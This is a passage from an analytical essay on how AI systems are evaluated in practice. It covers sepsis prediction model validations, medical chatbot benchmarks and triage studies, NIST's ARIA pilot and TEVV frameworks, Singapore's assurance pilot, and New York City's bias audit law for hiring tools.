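Hospitals had already run into a similar problem with a much simpler kind of AI. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

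Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked this claim on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find each case of sepsis. Of the 843 cases the model caught, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

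Epic and the hospital had tested the tool against different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that clinicians miss sepsis and that hospitals bill for it in different ways. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after treatment began. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the useful one, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Hospitals buy an early warning system to learn about sepsis before their doctors notice it, so Michigan's test was closer to what a buyer needs.

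Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This answers only part of the criticism. At a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases, and its AUC would still have been 0.63 because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within this range. The original version's AUC at the same sites was 0.65 to 0.84.

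False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The new version also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. An alert that caught 60% of the remaining cases would catch about 42% of the total. In August 2025 the new version was running at 95 health care organisations, but more than 100 still used the original.

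### Why the same model performs differently at two hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across published validations. Michigan's 0.63 was therefore not the model's true accuracy either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies into an average AUC of 0.65, and attributed nearly all the variation in results to differences between the sites and studies rather than to chance.

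A model's accuracy can vary between hospitals partly because they treat different patients. Wong and colleagues think the new version predicts sepsis better when the infection began outside the hospital. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department and the AUC was 0.90. At Michigan the figures were 39% and 0.82. The model caught 60% of cases at a threshold score of 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

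The frequency of sepsis affects how many alerts are false, even if the model is equally good everywhere. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. For every 1,000 patients:

| Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| 70 | 42 | 93 | 31% |

Nurses at the first hospital would have better reason to start ignoring the alerts.

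Results also depend on a hospital's working routines. A hospital that takes blood as soon as patients arrive will get usable scores earlier than one that takes it later. A hospital's own results can also go out of date. In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short.

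A hospital can use published figures to work out the effect of its sepsis rate, much as a buyer can reweight a benchmark. It needs its own records to choose a threshold and find out how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts. But Wong and colleagues could compare the four health systems only because they applied the same definition of sepsis at each and set the alert to catch the same share of cases. If each system had chosen its own definition, the results might have differed for the same reason that Epic's and Michigan's did in 2021.

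### HealthBench and MedHELM

Supporters of shared tests can reply that exam questions are a bad shared test. Several groups have built benchmarks closer to medical practice. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 marking criteria developed by 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. MedHELM covers a wider range of work. Gong and colleagues describe it as 35 benchmarks covering 121 tasks, which its developers drew up with the help of 29 clinicians.

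Models score lower on practice-based benchmarks than on exams. Gong and colleagues report scores of 45–69% on these benchmarks, including 60% on HealthBench, and call the difference a "knowledge-practice gap". The lower scores are weak evidence of such a gap, because a harder exam would also produce them. Gong and colleagues cite better evidence from a study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case summaries to 62.7% when the model had to get the information through a conversation.

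Better shared tests could catch several of the failures in Bean and colleagues' trial. A benchmark can include incomplete first messages and mark a model down if it gives advice without asking about the missing symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing this, as well as whether models correct a patient's unsafe plans. A benchmark could also describe the same headache in ten ways and check that the advice stays the same, or vary the user's country and check that the model gives the right emergency number.

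HealthBench cannot measure what a person does after reading a model's reply, because the model only adds that reply to a conversation that is already written. The criteria may reward a clear warning to go to hospital, but they cannot measure how many people would go. Bean and colleagues found the larger loss in what people did after the model replied.

The newer benchmarks also have practical problems. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, point out that much of MedHELM's data is restricted, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests in full. They ran HealthBench with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the grader instead of the usual GPT-4.1, so their scores may not be comparable with others on the same benchmark. The choice of grader can also favour particular products. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models held medical conversations, then graded their own and one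 another's work, and tended to favour their own answers.

Shared benchmarks can also include local content. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases from primary care in Kenya. Panels of doctors rated the answers without knowing who had written them, on criteria that included whether each answer suited the local context.

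### Tests of newer systems

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 test conditions. The chatbot recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

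According to Advisory Board (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is designed for follow-up questions. This is the usual argument for fitted evaluation, made here by a developer in response to an unfavourable result on a standard test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports it. But a more natural format will not necessarily give better results. Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial could ask and answer as many follow-up questions as they liked, yet they did worse than the models did when given the written scenario.

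Few studies have observed newer systems with real patients. Google tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 patients at one clinic while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot improved care. It was also so small that if one conversation in 33 needed stopping, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none.

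Professionals can misuse a model's advice as well. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions on skin conditions. They had not been told that some of the model's answers were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but sometimes relied on the wrong answers. Their average accuracy score would show the improvement but not the new mistakes that came from relying on the model.

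Larger trials with the public are under way or finished. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and ended in July 2025. Participants used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, according to Veeva's listing, but no results seem to have appeared yet. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is recruiting people to test an interface meant to help them describe their symptoms fully and understand the advice. This trial could show whether better design can prevent the losses that Bean and colleagues found.

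### What a single hospital would miss

A hospital that tested only on its own patients would learn about its thresholds, its laboratory and its nurses' response to alerts, none of which a shared benchmark can measure. It would probably learn little about rare harms. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 5,000. A hospital that reviewed 500 conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. Twenty hospitals that each reviewed 500 and pooled their findings would have an 86% chance, provided they agreed on what counts as dangerous advice and recorded it the same way.

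A shared test can also include many more emergencies than one hospital would see in a short trial, though it needs many to estimate a miss rate precisely. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot 112 cases, including 28 emergencies. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 missed none of the emergencies, but with only 28, each model's true miss rate could still be as high as 12%.

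The same three models chose the right level of urgency in only 42–46% of all cases. A crisis service that worries most about missed emergencies might accept that rate, while an overcrowded emergency department might not. Either could use the shared results to compare the 15 products before choosing one to try locally. A hospital that had tested only the chatbot it already owned could not tell whether another was safer.

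## Tests designed for one deployment: the NIST and Singapore programmes

A hospital that wants to test a chatbot on its own patients must first decide what to measure. Programmes from NIST and the Singapore government give evaluators common methods for designing such tests, but mostly leave the choice of questions to people who know the deployment.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests AI applications with people as well as with fixed prompts. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). NIST wrote three scenarios for them, in which a chatbot discusses a television series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), suggests food that suits the user's diet (Meal Planner) or helps to plan a trip (Pathfinder).

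These tasks stand in for more serious ones. NIST (2025) uses spoilers to represent private, proprietary or dangerous information, dietary needs to represent risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and travel advice to represent falsehoods that a model states confidently. This makes the tests harmless to run, but someone would still have to show that a chatbot that doesn't reveal the end of a series also won't reveal a customer's medical history. ARIA's pilot was therefore fitted to kinds of use rather than to any organisation's actual deployment.

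NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- In model testing, an evaluator enters a fixed list of prompts. NIST lists three for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner, including a request for Fourth of July hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease.
- In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
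- In field testing, people use the application for a purpose of their own within the scenario. They send as many messages as they like, then fill in a questionnaire.

An application broke its rules if it gave out prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so a TV chatbot could not pass by refusing to discuss anything. Seven annotators marked 508 conversations. Some judgements were hard even with written rules. Of the annotators' 741 answers on whether an application had broken a rule, 111 (15%) were "unable to determine".

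### How a measurement tree combines the evidence

ARIA collects questionnaire answers from testers and marks from annotators, at up to three levels for each application. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combines them in a "measurement tree", which summarises the data in stages and keeps every intermediate figure. The bottom of the tree contains the individual answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk.

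For the meal planner, the annotators' scores on five questions about model testing were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. In field testing, the annotators' marks came to 3.56 and the testers' own answers to 2.03, which average 2.80. The same calculation gives 3.39 for red teaming. The overall score is the highest of the three averages, 6.30.

| Risk score out of 10 | Travel planner | TV summariser | Meal planner |
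|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each describes a different application doing a different task. The scores are also imprecise. They come from 196 annotated sessions, with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and Greenberg and colleagues had not yet worked out how to calculate margins of error.

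Taking the highest score is cautious, since good results at two levels cannot offset a serious problem at the third. It also means one level determines the result. If NIST had averaged the three levels, the meal planner's score would have been 4.16.

Choices lower in the tree can matter just as much. Field testers' answers about the TV summariser produced scores of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00 on five questions. NIST took the median, 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would have cut the field testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the highest-scoring level, and the overall score would have fallen to 3.55. Both methods are defensible. With the tree, a reader who disagrees with NIST's choice can redo the calculation, which would be impossible with only the overall score.

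### What each level found

The travel planner did almost perfectly in model testing, which used five prompts about a weekend in Baltimore. Annotators gave it the best possible score for basic functionality, quality of response and up-to-date information. When people used it more freely, annotators found some out-of-date information, with risk scores of 3.18 in red teaming and 2.81 in field testing.

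Annotators found nothing wrong with the quality of the TV summariser's responses in model testing, but people in field testing were unimpressed. They gave it scores of 5.00 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which seems to correspond to the middle of the questionnaire's seven-point scale.

The same field testers strongly disagreed that the chatbot had revealed spoilers, while annotators gave the testers' conversations a score of 3.26 for broken rules. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. The annotators also looked for permitted information the chatbot had withheld, which the questionnaire did not cover, so the two results may not conflict. Red teaming produced the highest score for broken rules, 5.40.

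The meal planner showed the opposite pattern, doing poorly on scripted prompts but satisfying its users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real requests. Missed faults cannot explain the whole gap, because annotators also scored basic functionality at 9.00 in model testing and only 1.88 in field testing. Unrealistic prompts seem quite a plausible explanation, since one of the eight asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

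Some differences between levels arose because NIST asked different questions at each. For example, annotators looked for superfluous information only in red teaming and field testing, so model testing could not have revealed it. I would not put much weight on those scores.

The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. The scores may be this similar because of how NIST handled so little data, as two annotators made only 65 annotations in the whole category. However, three different models doing three different tasks could also be equally long-winded.

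An evaluator who had used only scripted prompts would probably have approved the travel planner and rejected the meal planner. This is a good reason to use more than one level of testing, although the pilot cannot show which level's results were correct where they differed.

NIST intended the full evaluation to be much larger. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Przybocki said that the pilot's risks could arise in many sectors. Future versions are meant to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk.

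### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore started with applications that organisations were already using. In February 2025 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the lessons. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Canada, France and Taiwan. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, and 12 involved a person in the workflow.

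Two of the pairings show how much the applications differed. Changi General Hospital worked with SoftServe on a tool that summarises medical reports. Changi Airport Group worked with Guardrails and PRISM Eval on AskMax, a "virtual concierge" chatbot. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis could harm a patient, whereas a wrong answer about airport shops is mostly a nuisance. But the airport's chatbot must handle whatever the public types into it.

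The AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot: testers should let the context determine which risks to test, expect to create test data, examine the steps inside an application as well as its output, and be cautious about using language models as judges. For a tool like the hospital's, testers might decide that omitting a diagnosis matters far more than clumsy wording. Doctors could then choose past reports and list the findings that each summary must contain. If the tool first extracts the findings and then writes the summary, testers should check the extracted list too, because the tool could drop a diagnosis at either step.

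Doctors would not have time to read every summary, so a language model might mark most of them. Suppose doctors mark 100 summaries themselves and find 20 faulty. The model flags 15 of those 20, but also 8 of the 80 good ones. It then flags 165 out of 1,000 new summaries. If *p* is the share that are really faulty:

0.75*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.165

This gives *p* = 0.10, so about 10% of the new summaries are faulty, not 16.5%. The correction assumes that the model makes mistakes at the same rates on the new summaries as on those the doctors marked. The hospital could not make this correction without the doctors' marks.

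Participants rarely used ready-made benchmark data, except to test whether public-facing applications produced unsafe content. This exception makes sense because an airport and a bank probably want their chatbots to avoid many of the same offensive or dangerous answers. For most other risks, participants used data made for the application, often with red teaming or simulations of unusual cases. Their choices are better evidence of what practitioners prefer than of what works, since the testing firms sell this kind of service.

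The participants still asked for industry standards on what to test and how to test it, because they did not want to design everything from scratch. They also asked for a scheme to accredit testers. IMDA responded with a starter kit of voluntary guidelines, which went out for consultation. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the consultation version covered four risks: hallucination (invented information), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial attack. In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the OECD lists among its members' and partners' AI initiatives.

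### The TEVV-Athlon framework

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 sets out a method that an organisation could follow without joining a pilot. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages:

1. Articulate and organise: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how.
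3. Apply and measure: it carries out the tests.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it interprets the results and considers what decisions they support.

NIST explains that the assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hospital's summariser, an event might be a week in which doctors try it on past cases, a tool might be the questionnaire they fill in afterwards, and a block might concern missed diagnoses. NIST intends the framework to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent.

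The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being good when people make it their target. NIST applies this to benchmarks, but Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, thinks organisations could also make completing the framework their target. They might complete all four stages, record that the system had "passed TEVV" and never ask whether they had measured the right risk. Bolton made much the same complaint about ISO 29119. Marks suggests that managers ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what limited the results and what they left untested.

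### From a worry to a measurement

The hardest part of such a method is probably turning a vague concern into something an evaluator can observe. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz deal with this in a process they call context specification. Their hypothetical example is a rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. The operator recruits controllers for 20 regions under time pressure.

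A language model can summarise policies and job adverts for the team, but Holmes and colleagues expect that people will usually have to explain the informal shortcuts and pressures. The team then names and defines each worry. For example, it treats rework for staff as a question of productivity and blame falling on frontline workers as one of accountability.

The worry that hurried recruiters will trust the tool's ranking falls under over-reliance. Holmes and colleagues list possible signs of it: how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether anyone records the overrides, and whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before the application.

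These are candidate indicators, and an evaluator still has to turn them into a test. Suppose recruiters override 10 of 200 rankings, a rate of 5%. That could mean that they trust the tool too much or that it is usually right. The operator could ask experienced managers to assess the same applicants without seeing the rankings. If the managers disagree with 20 of the rankings, the 10 overrides could have very different meanings:

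| | Recruiters use the tool well | Recruiters use it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rankings overridden | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Good rankings overridden | 0 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Overall override rate | 5% | 5% |

In the second case, recruiters let 19 bad rankings through and also spoil nine good ones. The operator can tell the two cases apart only by treating the managers' judgements as correct, and the managers may be wrong about who would make a good controller.

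Specifying the context also separates questions that evaluators can answer on a computer from those that require watching people at work. Evaluators could check without recruiters whether changing an applicant's name changes the ranking, but they would have to watch recruiters at work to measure over-reliance.

### A standard for designing tests

NIST has also proposed a general standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The standard, outlined in 2025, would help organisations state their objectives, derive requirements from them and choose suitable methods, with worked examples in an appendix. The outline treats testing as only one way to evaluate a system, and an evaluation could also include interviews with users.

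NIST plans to submit a full draft to the American committee that contributes to ISO and IEC's work on AI. After that, it expects to have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor. The proposal's structure partly follows the first part of ISO 29119. In August 2026 NIST still listed it as a draft outline.

TEVV-Athlon, context specification and the proposed standard all standardise how people design an evaluation but leave its content open. An organisation has more freedom under these methods than a company that claims tailored conformance to ISO 29119, because it does not have to justify leaving out particular documents. Like NIST's benchmark guidance, these methods start with the evaluator's aim. A context-driven tester could accept most of this compromise, though there are still some practical objections to it.

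### Whether anyone can compare the results

Greenberg and colleagues rank one measurement tree above another when both have the same structure and summarise their data in the same way, and the first scores at least as high as the second at every point. If the TV summariser and the meal planner had done the same task, neither would rank above the other, because the meal planner has the higher overall risk score (6.30 against 4.29) but the lower score in field testing (2.80 against 4.29).

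This rule is so strict that a tree with dozens of points will often produce no ranking. Two organisations that designed their own trees would usually not meet even the first condition, so a regulator could not use their reports to tell which system was riskier.

Many organisations don't need that kind of comparison. The rail operator could run its own test on two competing products, or on the same product a year later, and compare the results directly. Organisations that want to compare themselves with others could share part of a test. Holmes and colleagues mention a project at Virginia State University that aims to support shared libraries of definitions and scoring rules. If two rail operators defined over-reliance and counted overrides in the same way, they could compare that result even if the rest of their tests differed.

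### Who pays

Fitted evaluation takes a lot of skilled work. ARIA's annotators made 1,582 annotations. If each took ten minutes, the annotation alone took about 264 hours, or about 38 for each of the seven applications, not counting the testers' time or the design of the scenarios. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the upfront cost may be substantial.

A common method means no organisation has to invent its own procedure, but each must still interview staff, collect data and run the test. It therefore saves less than a shared benchmark, whose users also split the cost of writing the questions, as in the earlier break-even example. Context specification is also harder for small organisations, because it relies on policies, process maps and incident logs, which are often incomplete or out of date, and on people with both technical knowledge and interviewing skills.

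An organisation can limit the cost by running field studies only for questions that depend on how people behave. Language models can do some of the marking, though the Singapore pilot found that human experts were essential at every stage. One of the organisers told EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, that "the technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust". With these savings, a hospital or a bank may be able to afford its own tests. A shop with five employees would probably still need a ready-made test, or a supplier that had tested the product with similar shops.

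### Whether an organisation can choose questions it will pass

An organisation that designs its own evaluation can avoid awkward questions. The rail operator could measure how much time its tool saves and never check whether the tool rejects good applicants. It might still follow every stage of TEVV-Athlon and write a report that contains no false statements.

Holmes and colleagues want the process to include people who could be disadvantaged by the choice of criteria, such as job applicants. This would make it harder to leave out their concerns. But the operator would normally decide whom to invite and which concerns to keep, and Holmes and colleagues recognise that internal politics may limit what people can say or record.

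Outside testers help only if they can insist on pursuing a question. In Singapore, some deployers and testers chose each other, and the AI Verify Foundation matched the rest. A tester that hopes for more work from a deployer has some reason not to press it too hard. Participants proposed accreditation, which could set a minimum level of competence but would not remove that incentive.

Evaluators can also influence the result by deciding what counts after they have seen the data. In the ARIA pilot, NIST matched questions to the property it was measuring only after testing had finished. Nothing suggests it did so to favour anyone, and it says future evaluations can build this step into the design. An organisation could go further and publish its questions, scoring rules and pass mark before the test, along with the concerns it had decided not to examine. Outsiders could then object to an omission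 in time for it to be corrected. A regulator could also require every evaluation to include a few set questions and leave the rest open.

### Whether the method finds more faults

There is no good evidence yet that these methods find more faults than a standard test. Holmes and colleagues leave real deployments to future work. The Singapore pilot aimed to identify emerging practices. It paired each application with a tester, which does not show what a standard test would have found.

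ARIA comes closest, because it examined the same applications in several ways. Free conversations revealed faults that its scripted prompts had missed. But NIST wrote those prompts for the pilot, with at most eight per scenario. A good public benchmark might have included hundreds and done much better. The levels also differed in the number of people, the length of the conversations and the questions that annotators answered, so the pilot cannot show which of these differences explains the additional faults.

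A direct experiment would be feasible. Researchers could recruit 40 organisations about to deploy similar chatbots and randomly assign half to a fitted evaluation and half to a standard suite. Each group would get the same number of hours, including preparation, because preparation had a large effect in the experiments on exploratory testing. The researchers would then record the serious faults found before launch and in the six months after it. If fitted evaluations are better, users in that group should discover fewer faults after launch.

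## New York City's bias audit law: one required calculation

New York City requires employers to check one thing about their automated hiring tools, which is whether the tools select people of each sex and race at similar rates. The requirement comes from *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems and leaves the details to standards, whereas New York's law specifies the calculation.

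### What employers have to do

An employer may use a covered tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out the details. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30%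 each, the law applies. If a second employer uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and one of the interviews 40%, the law doesn't apply unless the score overrules the interviewers.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rule lists no qualifications for auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rule also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

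On its website, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

### The impact ratio

The central result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women for interview. The selection rates are 0.25 and 0.20, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. Auditors calculate ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Asian women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

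The law sets no pass mark. In the department's own example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and the law would not stop the employer from using the tool. Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is only a rule of thumb, but an employer that publishes a low ratio may attract a claim under discrimination law.

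The rule doesn't require a margin of error either. In the example of 700 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the women's ratio runs from about 0.60 to 1.06. The department's "culture fit" example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had, their ratio would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44.

### What the ratio leaves out

A low ratio is a useful warning, since an employer might otherwise never check whether its tool selects one group much less often than another. A high ratio is less informative because a tool can have one without picking able candidates. A tool that selected people at random would choose about the same share of every large group, so its ratios would be near 1. With small groups, even a random tool can look biased. If it selects a quarter of applicants, it has about a 23% chance of selecting three or fewer from a group of 20,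 giving that group a ratio of 0.6 or less against a large group selected at the expected rate.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the app makes such mistakes equally often for every group, its impact ratios will look excellent.

The law also doesn't require the calculation for age, disability or pregnancy. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that in 2023 settled a claim by the federal employment regulator that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. If a tool rejects 10% of men and 10% of women because of their age and treats everyone else alike, the impact ratio for women is still 1.

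The ratio for a scoring tool also does not reflect how recruiters use the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But recruiters, like those at the rail operator in the earlier example, may take the names at the top. If they interview the top ten, and eight of those are men, they interview 8% of the men and 2% of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

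### Pooled and invented data

Auditors must normally use data from real applicants, but they can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The pooled result may be very different from its own:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other employers | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
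| This employer | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 330 of 1,100 | 315 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

This employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.95 even though it selects men twice as often as women. According to the department's examples, an employer with three years of data can use either a pooled audit or one based on its own records, so it could pick whichever looks better.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, seemed to have posted results from the same analysis of tools from the vendor HireVue.

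If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, as about 16% of the reports did. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would give ratios near 1 in a large sample whatever the real tool does. The rule requires auditors to explain where test data came from, but not to show that it resembles real applications.

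Even real records are often incomplete, and 83% of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex. Suppose the earlier tool had also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 60/400 = 0.15 to 160/400 = 0.40, depending on how many were selected. With the men's rate still at 0.25, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this relies on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

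### How many employers published an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

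The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders cannot check these claims because they don't know how much weight an employer gives to a score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have published one.

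Employers may also withhold bad results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, since the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day and a discrimination case could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers hid unfavourable audits, though this doesn't prove that they did.

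Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. A full audit contains about 23 ratios, so this contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of all full audits would contain at least one.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, but state auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 potential problems.

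According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, those 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits. Even a perfect review of them would not have identified an employer that used a covered tool but published no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review audits more carefully, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.

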